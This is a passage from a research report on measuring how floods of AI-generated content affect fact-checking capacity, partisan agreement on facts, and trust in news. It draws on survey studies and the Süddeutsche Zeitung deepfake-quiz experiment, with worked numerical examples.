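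Most judges say they already work this way. Of those who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 82% would ask the challenger for some initial showing. But among those who described a real one, eight had asked for a showing and nine had not. The second group is small, but the difference is a reason to record what courts do as well as what judges expect to do. A useful record of each challenge would include the days it added to the case, what the experts cost and whether the jury saw the evidence.

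### How long verification takes

Outside court, a false claim of fakery has most of its effect before anyone has settled whether the item is fake. Verification time is therefore worth tracking as a separate indicator, measured from the first public claim that an item is fake to a published verdict with reasons.

Leaving out unsettled cases can make the typical time to settle a dispute look too short. Suppose checkers receive 100 disputed items and settle 32 within two days, 50 within nine days and 64 within a month, while the other 36 stay open. The median time is two days for settled items but nine days for all items. A team that gave up on its hardest cases would lower the first figure without settling anything faster.

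Delay also rises abruptly as a desk nears its capacity, as in the queueing example in the first section. The formula behind it assumes that items arrive at random and vary randomly in difficulty:

- Average time to clear an item = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Here are the results for a desk that can check 30 items a day:

| Arrivals a day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to clear an item | Average number of open items |
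|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 0.1 day | 2 |
| 25 | 83% | 0.2 day | 5 |
| 28 | 93% | 0.5 day | 14 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 day | 29 |
| 30 or more | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

Going from 20 to 25 arrivals adds about two and a half hours to the delay, which is easy to miss in a noisy series, while going from 28 to 29 adds half a day. The share of capacity in use gives an earlier warning than the delay, so a monitoring team should ask fact-checkers how many items come in and how many they could handle, as well as how long each one took.

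The desk can also slow down without extra arrivals. Wojciak and anlen report that proving a recording authentic is far harder than proving one fake, and that false accusations against authentic content are rising faster than AI manipulation. Suppose the desk can clear 30 items a day when all of them are fake. If a third are genuine and take twice as long, capacity falls to 22.5 a day. With 20 arrivals a day, the average time to clear an item rises from 0.1 day to more than 0.4.

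A busy desk also takes much longer to recover from a burst. If a desk can check 30 items a day and a war brings in 90 on one day, 60 are left unchecked. A desk that normally gets 20 items a day can check ten extra and clears the backlog in six days, while one that normally gets 28 can check only two extra and needs a month. This is the recovery time in the definition of resilience, and it depends heavily on the desk's spare capacity before the shock.

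The delay can also understate the overload, because real desks skip items that few people have seen. If a desk can check 30 items a day and receives 40, it has to ignore at least a quarter of them, but its average delay may barely change. Reports should therefore give both the delay and the share of widely seen claims that nobody checks.

### What investigators report about their workload

Figures on workload are scarce. Full Fact estimates that AI-generated content makes up nearly a quarter of its checks, but the estimate doesn't include hours. In Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can’t Trust Our Eyes*, journalists and open-source investigators described the pressures on their work in 2026 but gave no counts of items or hours.

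Several of those pressures reduce the capacity to verify footage and images. Alison Killing of the *Financial Times* said that far less footage was available from Iran and Gaza than from Syria and Ukraine, which leaves fewer clips to check against one another. The satellite company Planet Labs stopped releasing daily images of the Middle East in April. Manisha Ganguly of *The Guardian* said that work that once needed only a laptop and a phone now needs very expensive software. *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) notes that the BBC closed its social media investigations unit.

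Imogen Piper of the *Washington Post* worries more about proving that something is real than about proving that it is synthetic, and thinks investigators should not debunk every viral AI video. Being selective is a reasonable way to protect investigators' capacity.

Some investigators have responded by publishing sooner. After the killings of Renee Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, the open-source investigation group Bellingcat posted findings as it made them instead of waiting 24 hours for a finished article. Its founder, Eliot Higgins, expected the US government to put out false information and wanted to get ahead of it. A *Minnesota Star Tribune* journalist told Poynter (2026) that real and AI-generated videos were multiplying at the same time. In such cases, researchers should log the times of both the first verified finding and the full verdict, or they will miss the benefit of publishing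 early.

Faster verification can be less accurate. When an explosion hit the Al-Ahli hospital complex in Gaza in October 2023, visual investigators at several organisations analysed footage of it, and some of their conclusions contradicted one another. Corrections and editors' notes followed. A desk can shorten its verification time by checking less carefully, so the record should also show how many verdicts the desk later had to change.

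## Measuring whether opposing parties agree on facts

A fact-checker's verdict settles a dispute only if people on both sides accept it. Some surveys ask people whether they think opposing parties agree on the facts, while others test whether the parties' supporters give the same answers to factual questions. These measures are easy to confuse, but one can change without the other. For example, news coverage of polarisation could convince people that the other side disagrees with them about the facts, even if both sides' answers to factual questions stay the same.

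### Whether people think the parties agree

In three surveys, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked respondents to say either that the two sides can agree on basic facts even when they disagree about policy, or that they cannot.

| Survey | Whom the question was about | Said they cannot agree on basic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2016 | Most supporters of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton | 81% |
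| July–August 2018 | Most Republican and Democratic voters | 78% |
| March 2025 | Republican and Democratic voters | 80% |

Shearer (2025), in *Most Americans say Republican and Democratic voters cannot agree on basic facts*, describes views as essentially unchanged since 2016. Pew asked about two candidates' supporters just before the 2016 election and about the parties' voters in later years, so a difference of two or three points from 2016 could come from the wording.

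The series stayed flat as generative AI arrived, which may mean that synthetic content had not changed this perception by March 2025, a year before the flood of videos about the war in Iran. Three surveys are also too few to rule out a rise and fall between 2018 and 2025.

The share of Americans who say the parties can't agree on facts could also stay flat because of a ceiling, if about a fifth would say the parties can agree whatever happened. But some groups were well below that ceiling. Pew Research Center's *Republicans and Democrats agree* puts the 2018 share at 86% for conservative Republicans, 69% for adults under 30 and 64% for Hispanic adults. Tracking adults under 30 would be a better test than tracking the national total, since they had more room to change and probably see more synthetic video than older people do.

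The question may also be too coarse to detect a change. Someone who thinks the parties agree on four facts in ten, and a few years later thinks they agree on only one in ten, could truthfully answer "cannot agree" both times.

Views within the parties also changed, although the total was stable. Between 2018 and 2025, the share of Democrats who said the two sides cannot agree rose from 76% to 83%, while the share of Republicans fell from 81% to 79%. Trump was president in both years, so a change of president can't explain these shifts, and nothing in the data connects them to AI.

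In 2025 Pew asked respondents who saw no agreement between the parties on facts why that was. 67% said a major reason was that partisans interpret the same information differently, and 53% said a major reason was that they get different information altogether. The second reason is closer to what a flood of synthetic content might change, so the question is worth repeating, but so far there is only one measurement.

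A more sensitive version would ask respondents to estimate what share of the other party's supporters know a particular fact. If Democrats guess that 20% of Republicans know it and the true figure is 40%, they underestimate the other side by 20 points. Researchers could then track that error separately from the real disagreement.

### The partisan belief gap

The partisan belief gap is the difference between supporters of opposing parties in the share who hold a given factual belief. Suppose a survey asks about three facts:

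| Fact | Party A correct | Party B correct | Gap | Average correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 74% | 6 points | 77% |
| Second | 60% | 40% | 20 points | 50% |
| Third | 35% | 33% | 2 points | 34% |

The gap between the parties is smallest on the third fact, but about two thirds of each party fail to give the right answer. If most of them choose the same wrong answer, the parties share an error. A flood of synthetic content could also narrow the gap by leaving both parties less informed. If it reduced the share who know the second fact from 60% of one party and 40% of the other to 35% and 33%, the gap would fall from 20 points to 2.

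Researchers therefore need to report the gap between parties alongside the share of correct answers. Separating wrong answers from "don't know" also helps, because a flood that exhausts people may leave them with no belief instead of a false one.

In real data too, people can be more accurate about facts without agreeing more. Lee, Nyhan and colleagues, in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized*, compared 743 American state and local officials with samples of the public, the largest of which had 2,000 people. Most of the data come from early 2017. The questions covered eight disputed or commonly misjudged facts, such as the amount of voter fraud and the share of income tax that the richest 1% pay. The officials were more accurate on every question, by 0.09 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet Democratic and Republican officials were generally about as far apart as Democratic and Republican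 citizens, and on voter fraud they were further apart. So a campaign could make both parties better informed without bringing their beliefs closer together.

### How large the gaps are

Roush and Sood (2022), in *A Gap in Our Understanding*, compiled 162,083 responses to 187 questions from 47 American surveys between 1986 and 2016. For each question they judged which party the true answer suited, and counted the gap as positive if that party's supporters were more likely to know it. The average gap was 6.5 points, and fewer than a third of the gaps exceeded 10 points. In 28% of the questions the gap was negative, meaning that supporters of the party the answer suited were less likely to know it. Arguably more worrying, the average share of correct answers was about 42% in each party.

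Averaging the gaps without regard to direction gives 9.2 points. This average is more affected by sampling error because errors in opposite directions no longer cancel. If half the supporters of each party knew a fact and a survey sampled 400 from each, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly three points.

The average also depends heavily on which facts researchers choose. Rekker (2024), in *Factual belief polarization between Democrats and Republicans*, surveyed 2,253 Americans about income differences, immigration, climate change and defence spending. On every issue except immigration, the parties were at least as divided about present facts as about their ideals for the future. *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, a July 2020 survey, found an average gap of 29 points on five questions about COVID-19 and 32 points on topics such as gun control and voter fraud.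 But 81% of partisans on both sides correctly answered one COVID question, which asked whether people aged 65 and over accounted for a disproportionate number of deaths.

Roush and Sood's average is lower because they used a broader mix of questions, including some with no obvious partisan angle. Neither average is wrong, but a tracker that switched from their mix to the other would show a fourfold rise in disagreement even if disagreement hadn't changed.

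### How questions widen the gap

Vague answers such as "got better" and "stayed about the same" widened the partisan gap by more than six points in Roush and Sood's analysis. In their example, two experts, a Democrat and a Republican, both know that unemployment rose from 4.0% to 4.2% under a Republican president. The Democrat might reasonably say that it got worse and the Republican that it stayed about the same, and the survey would wrongly record a difference in knowledge.

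Pressing people to answer has a larger effect. In *A Measurement Gap* (Shen, Sood and Weitzel, 2025), participants in 2017 answered nine questions on subjects such as Barack Obama's birthplace and the causes of global warming. One version had no "don't know" option, gave a little background on each topic and mentioned that some people believed the false answer. In that version, people were 35 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the truth suited their party than when it didn't. Removing the remark about other people's beliefs made no real difference. But when the researchers added a "don't know" option and told participants that it was fine not to know, the gap fell to 21 points, a 40% reduction.

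Most commercial polls don't offer an explicit "don't know" option, and this format produces the wider gap between parties. Shen and colleagues cite an analysis of 180 media polls in which fewer than 9% offered an explicit "don't know" or "not sure".

Mentioning a party in the question can affect answers even more. In a 2012 experiment, Shen and colleagues asked 2,000 Americans whether unemployment had risen or fallen since the 2010 midterm elections. Half the respondents read a reminder that Republicans had regained control of Congress in those elections, and the other half read that Democrats had kept the Senate. Unemployment had fallen, which reflected well on President Obama. Democrats were only 4 percentage points more likely than Republicans to know this after the Republican reminder, but 20 points more likely after the Democratic one.

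Shen and colleagues also tried counting only confident answers. One group rated each claim from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true), and the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it was at the correct end of the scale. The gap on the nine questions fell to about 10 points. Scores from this format had an average correlation of 0.35 with education, political interest and voting. The average was 0.30 for the multiple-choice version without encouragements to guess and 0.11 for the version with all of them. This suggests that the stricter formats measure knowledge better.

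Scoring can also be too strict. In a second survey, participants got credit only if they rated the right answer 10 and every wrong answer 0. On three of the four questions, the published estimates imply that 2% of people or fewer passed, compared with 18% to 30% under ordinary scoring. Shen and colleagues report that the partisan gap nearly disappeared on these questions. With so few people passing, the gap had to be small, and a flood of synthetic content could not have lowered the pass rate much further. A tracker should therefore keep the full ratings and report the gap at two or three levels of confidence.

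### Expressive responding

Some of the remaining gap may come from expressive responding, which means answering a survey question to show loyalty rather than to report a belief. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president might still say that it rose. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, tested whether people give answers that flatter their party even when they know, or could have worked out, a less flattering answer.

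Shen and colleagues think that most of the inflation comes from people who don't know the answer and guess in their party's favour. Such guesses may be sincere, as when a Republican assumes that the economy did badly under a Democrat. This matters for floods of synthetic content because a convincing fake might give a firm belief to someone who is guessing, whereas someone who secretly knows the truth needs no new evidence.

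Researchers usually test for expressive responding, in which people answer to show party loyalty rather than to report what they believe, by paying a random group for correct answers. Payment gives these people a reason to stop, so the gap between the parties' answers should shrink. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) found that it did, as did Prior and colleagues. Both teams offered only small sums.

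Peterson and Iyengar (2021), in *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior*, found that cheerleading, or giving insincere answers that favor one's own party, inflated the partisan gap in factual beliefs "only modestly". Dolan (2020), in *The partisan divide in factual beliefs is not just insincere political cheerleading*, reports that the study's 2,700 participants judged statements that politicians were still fighting over, such as the claim that millions of people voted illegally in 2016. Before answering, each participant picked one of five news articles on the topic. Paying participants did not change which articles they chose. The researchers also tracked the web browsing of 855 participants and found that the political slant of what they read at home matched their choices in the study, which is good evidence that the choices were sincere.

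The COVID survey used a similar design and paid either $0.25 or $1 for each correct answer. The larger payment raised accuracy by 3 points, and the smaller one by a statistically insignificant 1 point. If the whole 3-point rise came from people whose party was not favored by the correct answer, and they gave about half of the answers, their accuracy would have risen by 6 points and the 29-point gap would have shrunk by about a fifth.

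That is close to the average in the largest review, Matthew Graham's 2026 reanalysis of 44 studies with 242 questions. *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, a summary of the review, reports that treatments meant to reduce expressive responding shrank the partisan difference by about 25% and raised the correlation between the average Democrat's and the average Republican's answers from 0.81 to 0.86. The correlation was already high because the two groups tend to give similar answers to the same questions, even where one leans further than the other.

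Researchers still disagree about the size of the effect. *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022) described the evidence for insincere answers on divisive subjects as limited and ambiguous. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the questions, since people may be more willing to give up a convenient answer about an old unemployment rate than one about a current controversy. Graham and Yair (2023) found that belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election was unusually sincere compared with other false beliefs. They caution that people may sincerely hold a belief and still have doubts, so a test for sincerity doesn't show how firmly they hold it.

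Paying respondents may not reveal what they know. Graham and Yair found in *Less Partisan but No More Competent* that reducing expressive responding made answers less partisan but no more accurate. If so, the smaller gap among paid respondents is a better estimate of sincere disagreement, but it isn't evidence that the public knows the facts.

Paid respondents can also look up the answers. Graham avoided this in an experiment in April and May 2025 by asking more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic figures the government had not yet published. He calls this "betting on the future" in Dolan's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (2025). Republicans' predictions were more optimistic than Democrats' by 0.44 standard deviations without payment and by 0.38 with a $2 bonus for a correct prediction, but the reduction was not statistically significant.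 Graham also says that about 40% of earlier published estimates found no effect.

A constant amount of expressive responding does little harm to tracking over time, because it inflates the gap between parties by the same amount in every wave. A change in it could look like the effect of a flood. Suppose the gap rises from 20 points to 26 in a year but stays at 15 among respondents paid for correct answers. Then people have become more eager to show loyalty, while their beliefs have probably stayed the same. Paying a random fifth of respondents in every wave would be a cheap way to detect this.

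### Two sets of questions

A survey meant to detect damage from synthetic content needs to cover some facts that a flood of it may have affected and others that it probably did not.

The control set should contain questions about long-standing facts with a partisan angle, worded the same way every year. One could be about the US budget deficit during Bill Clinton's first term. The deficit fell from $255 billion to $22 billion, but Roush and Sood cite a 1996 survey in which only 39% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans knew that it had fallen. A change in answers to such questions would point to general polarisation, or to a change in who takes the survey or how people answer it. Half of the facts should suit each party, because otherwise a general drift towards one side would look like a change in knowledge.

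The other set should cover events from the past few months that were the subject of widely circulated synthetic content. For spring 2026, it could include whether Benjamin Netanyahu was still alive. The survey should ask about the event without showing or describing any clip, since the aim is to find out what people believe about the world. Researchers could identify the events from an exposure-weighted sample like the one SIMODS collects. If they chose the events by hand, they would probably pick the most notorious fakes, which tend to concern subjects the parties already disagree on.

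Recent events are harder to know about than old ones, even without fakes, so the second set also needs a few events that had heavy news coverage but little synthetic content.

Suppose a survey produces these results in two successive years, with two different outcomes for the recent events:

| Questions | Parties A and B correct, year 1 | Parties A and B correct, year 2 | Change in average accuracy | Change in gap |
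|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-standing facts | 62% and 50% | 61% and 49% | −1 | 0 |
| Recent events, if the flood divides the parties | 56% and 44% | 54% and 34% | −6 | +8 |
| Recent events, if the flood misleads both | 56% and 44% | 42% and 30% | −14 | 0 |

In both cases, answers about long-standing facts barely change, so a general change in respondents is an unlikely explanation. A survey that reported only the gap between parties would miss the second case, even though more knowledge is lost there. The gap could also widen without anyone believing a fake, because people more readily reject authentic images that clash with their party's views.

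The choice of events adds a lot of noise. In Roush and Sood's data, the gaps had a standard deviation of 11.3 points across questions. If recent events vary as much, the average gap over ten events has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and the change between two years with different events has a standard error of about 5 points. The 8-point rise in the table could then be due to chance, no matter how many people responded. With 40 events a year, the standard error of the change falls to about 2.5 points, which is small enough to detect the rise. Each respondent would need to answer only ten of the 40.

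If the next survey wave repeated last year's questions about recent events, it would show whether false beliefs about those events had faded. This would measure recovery directly, which isn't possible when the questions constantly change.

Researchers also have to know the right answer, which is difficult for recent events. Roush and Sood left out two questions about Iraq because the source dataset counted it as correct to say that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The COVID survey counted it as correct to reject the claim that the virus was man-made in a Chinese laboratory, and its notes cite only the scientific consensus at the time. A survey team can collect answers soon after an event and score them once investigators have settled what happened. It should publish the scoring rule beforehand and drop any question that stays unsettled.

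The questions themselves can follow the lessons above:

- Offer concrete answers, such as ranges of numbers, instead of "better" or "worse".
- Include "don't know" and tell people that it is an acceptable answer.
- Leave out party names and any mention of what other people believe.
- Ask how confident people are in their answers.

Adding a few invented claims to a survey would help to measure guessing. CCPP, a research centre at Northwestern University, describes an eight-wave survey during and after the 2020 election in which Garrett, Bond and Nisbet used pairs of "decoy falsehoods". These were plausible but fabricated statements, one critical of Democrats and the other of Republicans. Nobody could have seen a decoy before the survey, so belief in it can only come from guessing, loyalty or a general readiness to think badly of the other side. If 25% of a party's supporters accept the decoys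 and 30% accept a false claim that actually circulated, exposure to that claim may account for as little as five percentage points.

### Countries with more than two parties

With several parties there are several gaps. The simplest summary is the distance between the best-informed party and the worst-informed one, but a small party can determine it almost alone. An alternative is the average gap between two people chosen at random from different parties:

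- G = Σ wᵢwⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ| ÷ Σ wᵢwⱼ

Here p is the share of a party's supporters who know the fact, w is the party's share of all supporters, and the sums run over every pair of parties. With two parties, G is the ordinary gap.

Suppose four parties have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all supporters, and 70%, 60%, 50% and 20% of their supporters know a fact. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is 50 points, while G is about 21. If the smallest party's figure fell to 10%, the gap would grow by 10 points and G by only about 2.6. Both are worth reporting, because a flood aimed at one small party's supporters would mainly affect the gap.

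Parties also split, merge and disappear. If a party divides into a well-informed half and a badly informed half, G can rise without anyone changing their mind. Researchers can reduce this problem by grouping respondents into broad political blocs, or by recalculating earlier waves with the new groups. For facts about a government's performance, supporters of the governing parties and of the opposition are the natural groups to compare, as long as the analysis allows for people who change sides when the coalition changes.

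The American method of asking people which party they identify with may work less well elsewhere. *Expressive Versus Instrumental Partisanship in Multiparty European Systems* (2018) found that committed partisans in four European democracies behave much like American ones, but that the level of party identification varies by country. Where few people identify with a party, comparing identifiers describes only a committed minority. Asking how people voted at the last election covers more of the public, and nonvoters can form their own group.

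Comparing the level of G between countries is riskier than following one country over time. *Epistemic Vulnerability and the Structures of Political and Media Systems*, a dissertation that scores Western democracies on disinformation, distrust of the news media and feelings of disorientation, found that vulnerability is related to polarisation, the size of the party system and the audience for public broadcasting. A higher G in Spain than in Sweden could therefore reflect long-standing differences in politics and media. Tracking G within Spain, using the same questions and the same blocs, at least removes the differences that don't change from year to year.

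## Comparing stated trust in news with what readers do

Most people learn about recent events through the news, so researchers who track what people know often also track how much they trust the news. A fall in trust is harder to interpret than a fall in knowledge, because people may have given up on the news or may just have become more selective about sources.

### What the yearly trust survey measures

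The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, one of the largest yearly surveys of trust, uses a poll by the company YouGov of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. In it, 37% said they trusted the news, the lowest share since the institute began asking in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48 markets, most sharply in the Philippines, Ireland, Thailand and Peru. Concern about misinformation rose, and 62% worried about telling real from fake online.

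On the trust question, 37% agree that they can trust most news most of the time. The remaining 63% include people who neither agree nor disagree, so not all of them distrust the news. The other question asks whether people are concerned about what is real and what is fake, not whether they can tell the difference. Someone who has only read about deepfakes can give the same answer as someone who fell for one.

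The count of 29 markets is weaker evidence than the overall figure. If each market's figure were equally likely to rise or fall, there would be about a one in ten chance of 29 or more falling. The overall figure rests on so many answers that its sampling error is a fraction of a point. The comparison with the early years is rough, though, because the institute surveyed only a dozen countries in 2015.

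A change in where people get their news can also lower the trust figure. A reader might rate a newspaper's reliability at 8 out of 10 and the clips in a social media feed at 3. If 70% of that reader's news comes from the paper and the rest from the feed, the average rating is 6.5. If the paper's share drops to 40%, the average falls to 5.0, even though the reader's opinion of each source hasn't changed. The institute found that social media and video networks had overtaken both television news and news organisations' own sites and apps as the most widely used way of getting news, so this shift could account for part of the fall in trust.

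Jim Egan, the lead author, pointed to competition for people's attention. In the University of Oxford's *Trust in news is at a ten-year low*, which announced the results, Egan said that some people disengage, others rely on whatever appears in their feeds, and many are unsure what to trust, but that people "continue largely to trust news providers they are most familiar with". If so, asking about news in general could show a decline that asking about each person's usual sources would not.

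### A quiz for newspaper readers

Testing whether trust and behaviour move together requires recording both for the same people. Campante and colleagues did this in their experiment with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email and 1% of visitors to its site through a pop-up. The researchers randomly gave each of the 17,199 participants one of two quizzes.

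The AI quiz used three pairs of pictures, each with one real photo and one AI-generated image. Participants said whether the left picture, the right picture, both or neither was AI-generated. The control quiz used the same real photos, along with the originals that the researchers had modified to make the AI images, and participants said which countries the photos came from.

People got 28% of the answers right in the AI quiz and 88.4% in the control quiz. Picking at random among the four options would give 25% on average, and someone who knew that each pair contained exactly one AI image would average 50% by guessing. About 36% of the people who took the AI quiz got every pair wrong, and 2% got all three right.

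Participants rated the AI quiz 4.7 out of 6 for difficulty and the control quiz 1.5. This gap makes the results harder to interpret, because the AI quiz group both learned something about AI images and did badly on a test. As a check, the researchers compared control participants who found their quiz hard with those who found it easy, and the two groups behaved alike. But these participants were not randomly assigned to find the quiz hard or easy, and few of them found it hard. An equally hard quiz on another subject would be a better control.

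After the quiz, participants rated how problematic it is that people can easily create and spread realistic disinformation. The control group averaged about 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, and the AI quiz raised the average by 0.22 points, or about 0.3 standard deviations. Because the control average was only half a point below the maximum, the scale may have understated how much concern grew.

### Why two figures exist for the fall in trust

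Participants also rated their trust in six news outlets and platforms from 0 to 3. The AI quiz lowered the average rating of all six, including the newspaper that ran the quiz. In the table, ARD and ZDF are Germany's public broadcasters and *Bild* is a tabloid.

| Source | Trust in control group (0–3) | Fall after AI quiz | Fall in standard deviations | Fall as share of control level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
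| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | 0.019 | 0.06 | 0.7% |
| ARD/ZDF | 2.80 | 0.023 | 0.05 | 0.8% |
| *Bild* | 0.82 | 0.049 | 0.06 | 6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | 0.047 | 0.07 | 6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | 0.020 | 0.04 | 8% |
| X | 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.06 | 12% |
| Index of all six | about 1.38 | 0.037 | 0.09 | 3% |

Campante and colleagues reported a fall in trust of 0.1 standard deviations in their 2025 working paper and 0.05 in their July 2026 conference slides. Most likely, the first figure is for the index, which averages several ratings, and the second is for a typical single outlet, since the full-sample results contain both. Averaging cancels out much of what is peculiar to each rating, so people differ less on the index than on the separate ratings, and a similar fall is a larger fraction of its standard deviation. The two figures don't show that the effect halved between versions.

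The fall was small either way. The newspaper's rating would drop by 0.019 if 19 in every 1,000 readers lowered it by one step. X has the largest percentage fall in the last column, mostly because it had so little trust to begin with.

### Visits and cancellations

The researchers could link the survey answers of about 5,900 participants to their browsing on the newspaper's site. These readers averaged about 4.7 visits a day. In the three days after the quiz, the AI group's daily visits rose by 0.114, or about 2.5%, relative to the control group's.

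Price (2025), in *AI increases misinformation–and the value of trusted news*, a summary for a publishers' trade body, says the rise in visits lasted more than two weeks. The researchers' breakdown by period supports this less strongly. The gain was 0.085 visits a day in the first five days, 0.063 in the next five, and 0.033 in days 16 to 20, and only the gain in the first five days was statistically significant.

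The extra visits came mainly from people who were already heavy readers of the paper. They gained 0.26 visits a day on a base of 11.5. Light readers showed no gain, but they visited so rarely that the experiment could not have detected a rise or fall of a fifth in their visits. The increase didn't come from curiosity about AI, since the quiz did not lead people to click on more articles about it.

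Five months later, the share of readers still subscribed was 1.2 percentage points higher in the AI group than in the control group. Based on the published averages, about 4.1% of the control group and 2.9% of the AI group had cancelled, a reduction of a little under a third. That is a difference of roughly 37 people in a sample of 6,158 subscribers. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.3 to 2.1 points, so the true reduction in cancellations could be as small as 7% or as large as half.

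The gap in cancellations kept growing, from 0.4 points after two months to 1.2 after five, even though the extra visits had faded within weeks. This is odd, since both effects should have faded together if people stay subscribed because they read more. Perhaps the quiz changed how readers valued having the paper available, and the change only showed when they next thought about cancelling.

On average, the AI quiz did not change how much participants said they would pay for a subscription. Price reports a 3.5% increase among readers who had struggled most to tell the images apart. Without the subscription records, researchers would have found lower trust in the paper and no greater willingness to pay for it, and would probably have concluded that the quiz had harmed the paper.

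### How lower trust can raise demand

Campante and colleagues explain the result with a model in which readers want accurate information and prefer sources with less error. Generative AI exposes every source to the same additional error, Δ, but a trustworthy outlet can check material before publishing it, so its own error rises by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1. Readers then have reason to trust every source less, including the trustworthy outlet, but they may still want more of its reporting because the alternatives' accuracy has fallen further.

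Suppose a reader divides attention between a newspaper and a feed in inverse proportion to the variance of each source's errors. The variance starts at 1 for the newspaper and 3 for the feed, and AI adds 3 to the feed's variance.

| Paper's protection | Variance of paper | Variance of feed | Attention to paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| None (α = 1) | 4 | 6 | 60% |
| Partial (α = 0.5) | 2.5 | 6 | 71% |
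| Strong (α = 0.2) | 1.6 | 6 | 79% |

In this example the paper gains readers only if α is below one third. Partial checking is not enough, because the paper started out much more accurate, so it loses more from the same added error. The researchers likewise predict gains only for outlets that are trustworthy enough. They also expect better outlets to invest more in checking and to be able to charge higher prices.

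The experiment fits the model but tested only part of it. The quiz changed what readers believed about AI images, while the quality of the news stayed the same. In a real flood of synthetic content, the newspaper might publish a convincing fake, and α would turn out to be higher than readers had assumed. Thorson's *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* offers some support for the general idea, concluding that many Americans see established media as a defense against threats to the information environment.

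### How far the result applies

Among people who took a quiz, 94% subscribed to the same quality newspaper, and their trust in it averaged 2.9 out of 3. About half were 60 or older. When the quiz raised doubts, most could turn to a newspaper they already trusted and paid for. People without such an outlet might respond to the same doubts by giving up on news. The data also cover only the newspaper's own site, so the extra visits may have replaced visits to another reliable outlet. One of the four researchers works for the newspaper, which stands to gain from the finding, although random assignment and a preregistered plan limit how much that could matter.

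The registered plan, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (Campante, 2025), included comparisons of heavy with light readers and of people who did well on the quiz with those who did badly, and described the direction of these differences as uncertain. In the results, the researchers split people by how hard they had found the quiz, which is closely related to how well they did. Those who found it hard became more concerned, visited more and cancelled less than the others, but the differences in visits and cancellations are small enough to be due to chance.

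The quiz also made people think about fakes for about four minutes, which is very different from living with a flood of them for months. In February 2026 the researchers surveyed a different sample of 1,683 people to look for longer-run effects, and found no difference in concern between the AI group and the control group (−0.02 standard deviations). That estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the original 0.3, so the concern had probably faded.

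The follow-up found no significant effect on trust either, but for most outlets it was too small to detect falls as slight as those in 2025. Its participants rated the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* 2.997 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.90 in the first experiment. The rating was higher because the second sample was more loyal, so treating the two surveys as a time series would wrongly suggest that trust in the paper had risen.

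A second trial has finished, but the researchers' July 2026 slides don't include its results. *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (Campante and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to divide about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers into three groups. One group got an email with an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another got an ordinary story by email, and the third got no email. The outcomes are browsing and subscriptions.

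The trial's size may matter less than it seems, because only people who open the article can respond to it. With 50,000 people in a group, the trial could detect a difference of about 0.35 points in cancellations. If the article has the same effect on its readers as the first quiz, about 30% of the group would have to read it to produce a difference that large across the whole group. The trial also doesn't list trust among its outcomes, so it can't test whether trust falls while use rises.

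### Doubt about an outlet's own pictures

Doubt about images in general seems to have sent readers towards a paper they trusted, but doubt about an outlet's own images may work against that outlet. The British experiment by Adena and colleagues showed people a news photo or an AI version of it, and let them sign up for a newsletter from The Conversation, the academic news site that had published the article. The sign-ups measured demand, although the researchers never sent the newsletter.

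| Image with the article | Asked for the newsletter |
|---|---|
| Real photo, no credit | 36.5% |
| Real photo with agency credit | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 37.0% |
| AI image with label | 37.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and the sample was large enough to make average effects above about 5.5 to 7.8 points unlikely. The researchers then split people by whether they had correctly identified the image. The AI image lowered demand by about 10 points among those who had and raised it by about 10 points among those who had not. They conclude that AI images put people off an outlet only when people recognise the images as AI-generated.

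The symmetry comes from splitting people by whether they answered correctly. People who answered correctly said "AI" if they saw the AI image and "real" if they saw the photo, and people who answered wrongly did the reverse. Both comparisons therefore measure how much less often people who said "AI" signed up than people who said "real", whatever they had seen. If 32% of those who said "AI" and 42% of those who said "real" signed up, the average would be about 37% whichever image people saw, as it was.

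As with the ratings of the outlet, believing the image was AI may not have caused the lower demand, because people gave their view of the image only after deciding on the newsletter. The labels allow a better test because the researchers assigned them at random. The label on the AI image raised the share of people who said "AI" by about 6 points, while the agency credit on the real photo lowered it by about 4. Using only the differences in belief that the labels produced, the researchers found that believing an image was AI lowered people's rating of the outlet. The estimate for sign-ups was also negative but too imprecise to be conclusive. This test is still imperfect because a label can put people off in other ways. For example, one participant took it to mean that AI had written the whole article.

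If believing that an image is AI-generated does reduce demand, authentic outlets are at risk too, because nearly half of those who saw the uncredited real photo thought it was AI-generated. A flood of synthetic content could then reduce an honest outlet's readership even if the outlet published no synthetic images.

### Pairing trust with behaviour

Separate questions about reliable and unreliable sources make it easier to tell damage from sensible caution:

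- Relative trust = average trust in reliable sources − average trust in unreliable sources

Here are two invented countries in which people use the two kinds of source about equally, so that trust in news overall is the average of the two:

| Measure | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in news overall | 40% → 37% | 40% → 37% |
| Trust in reliable sources | 60% → 59% | 60% → 53% |
| Trust in unreliable sources | 20% → 15% | 20% → 21% |
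| Relative trust | 40 → 44 points | 40 → 32 points |
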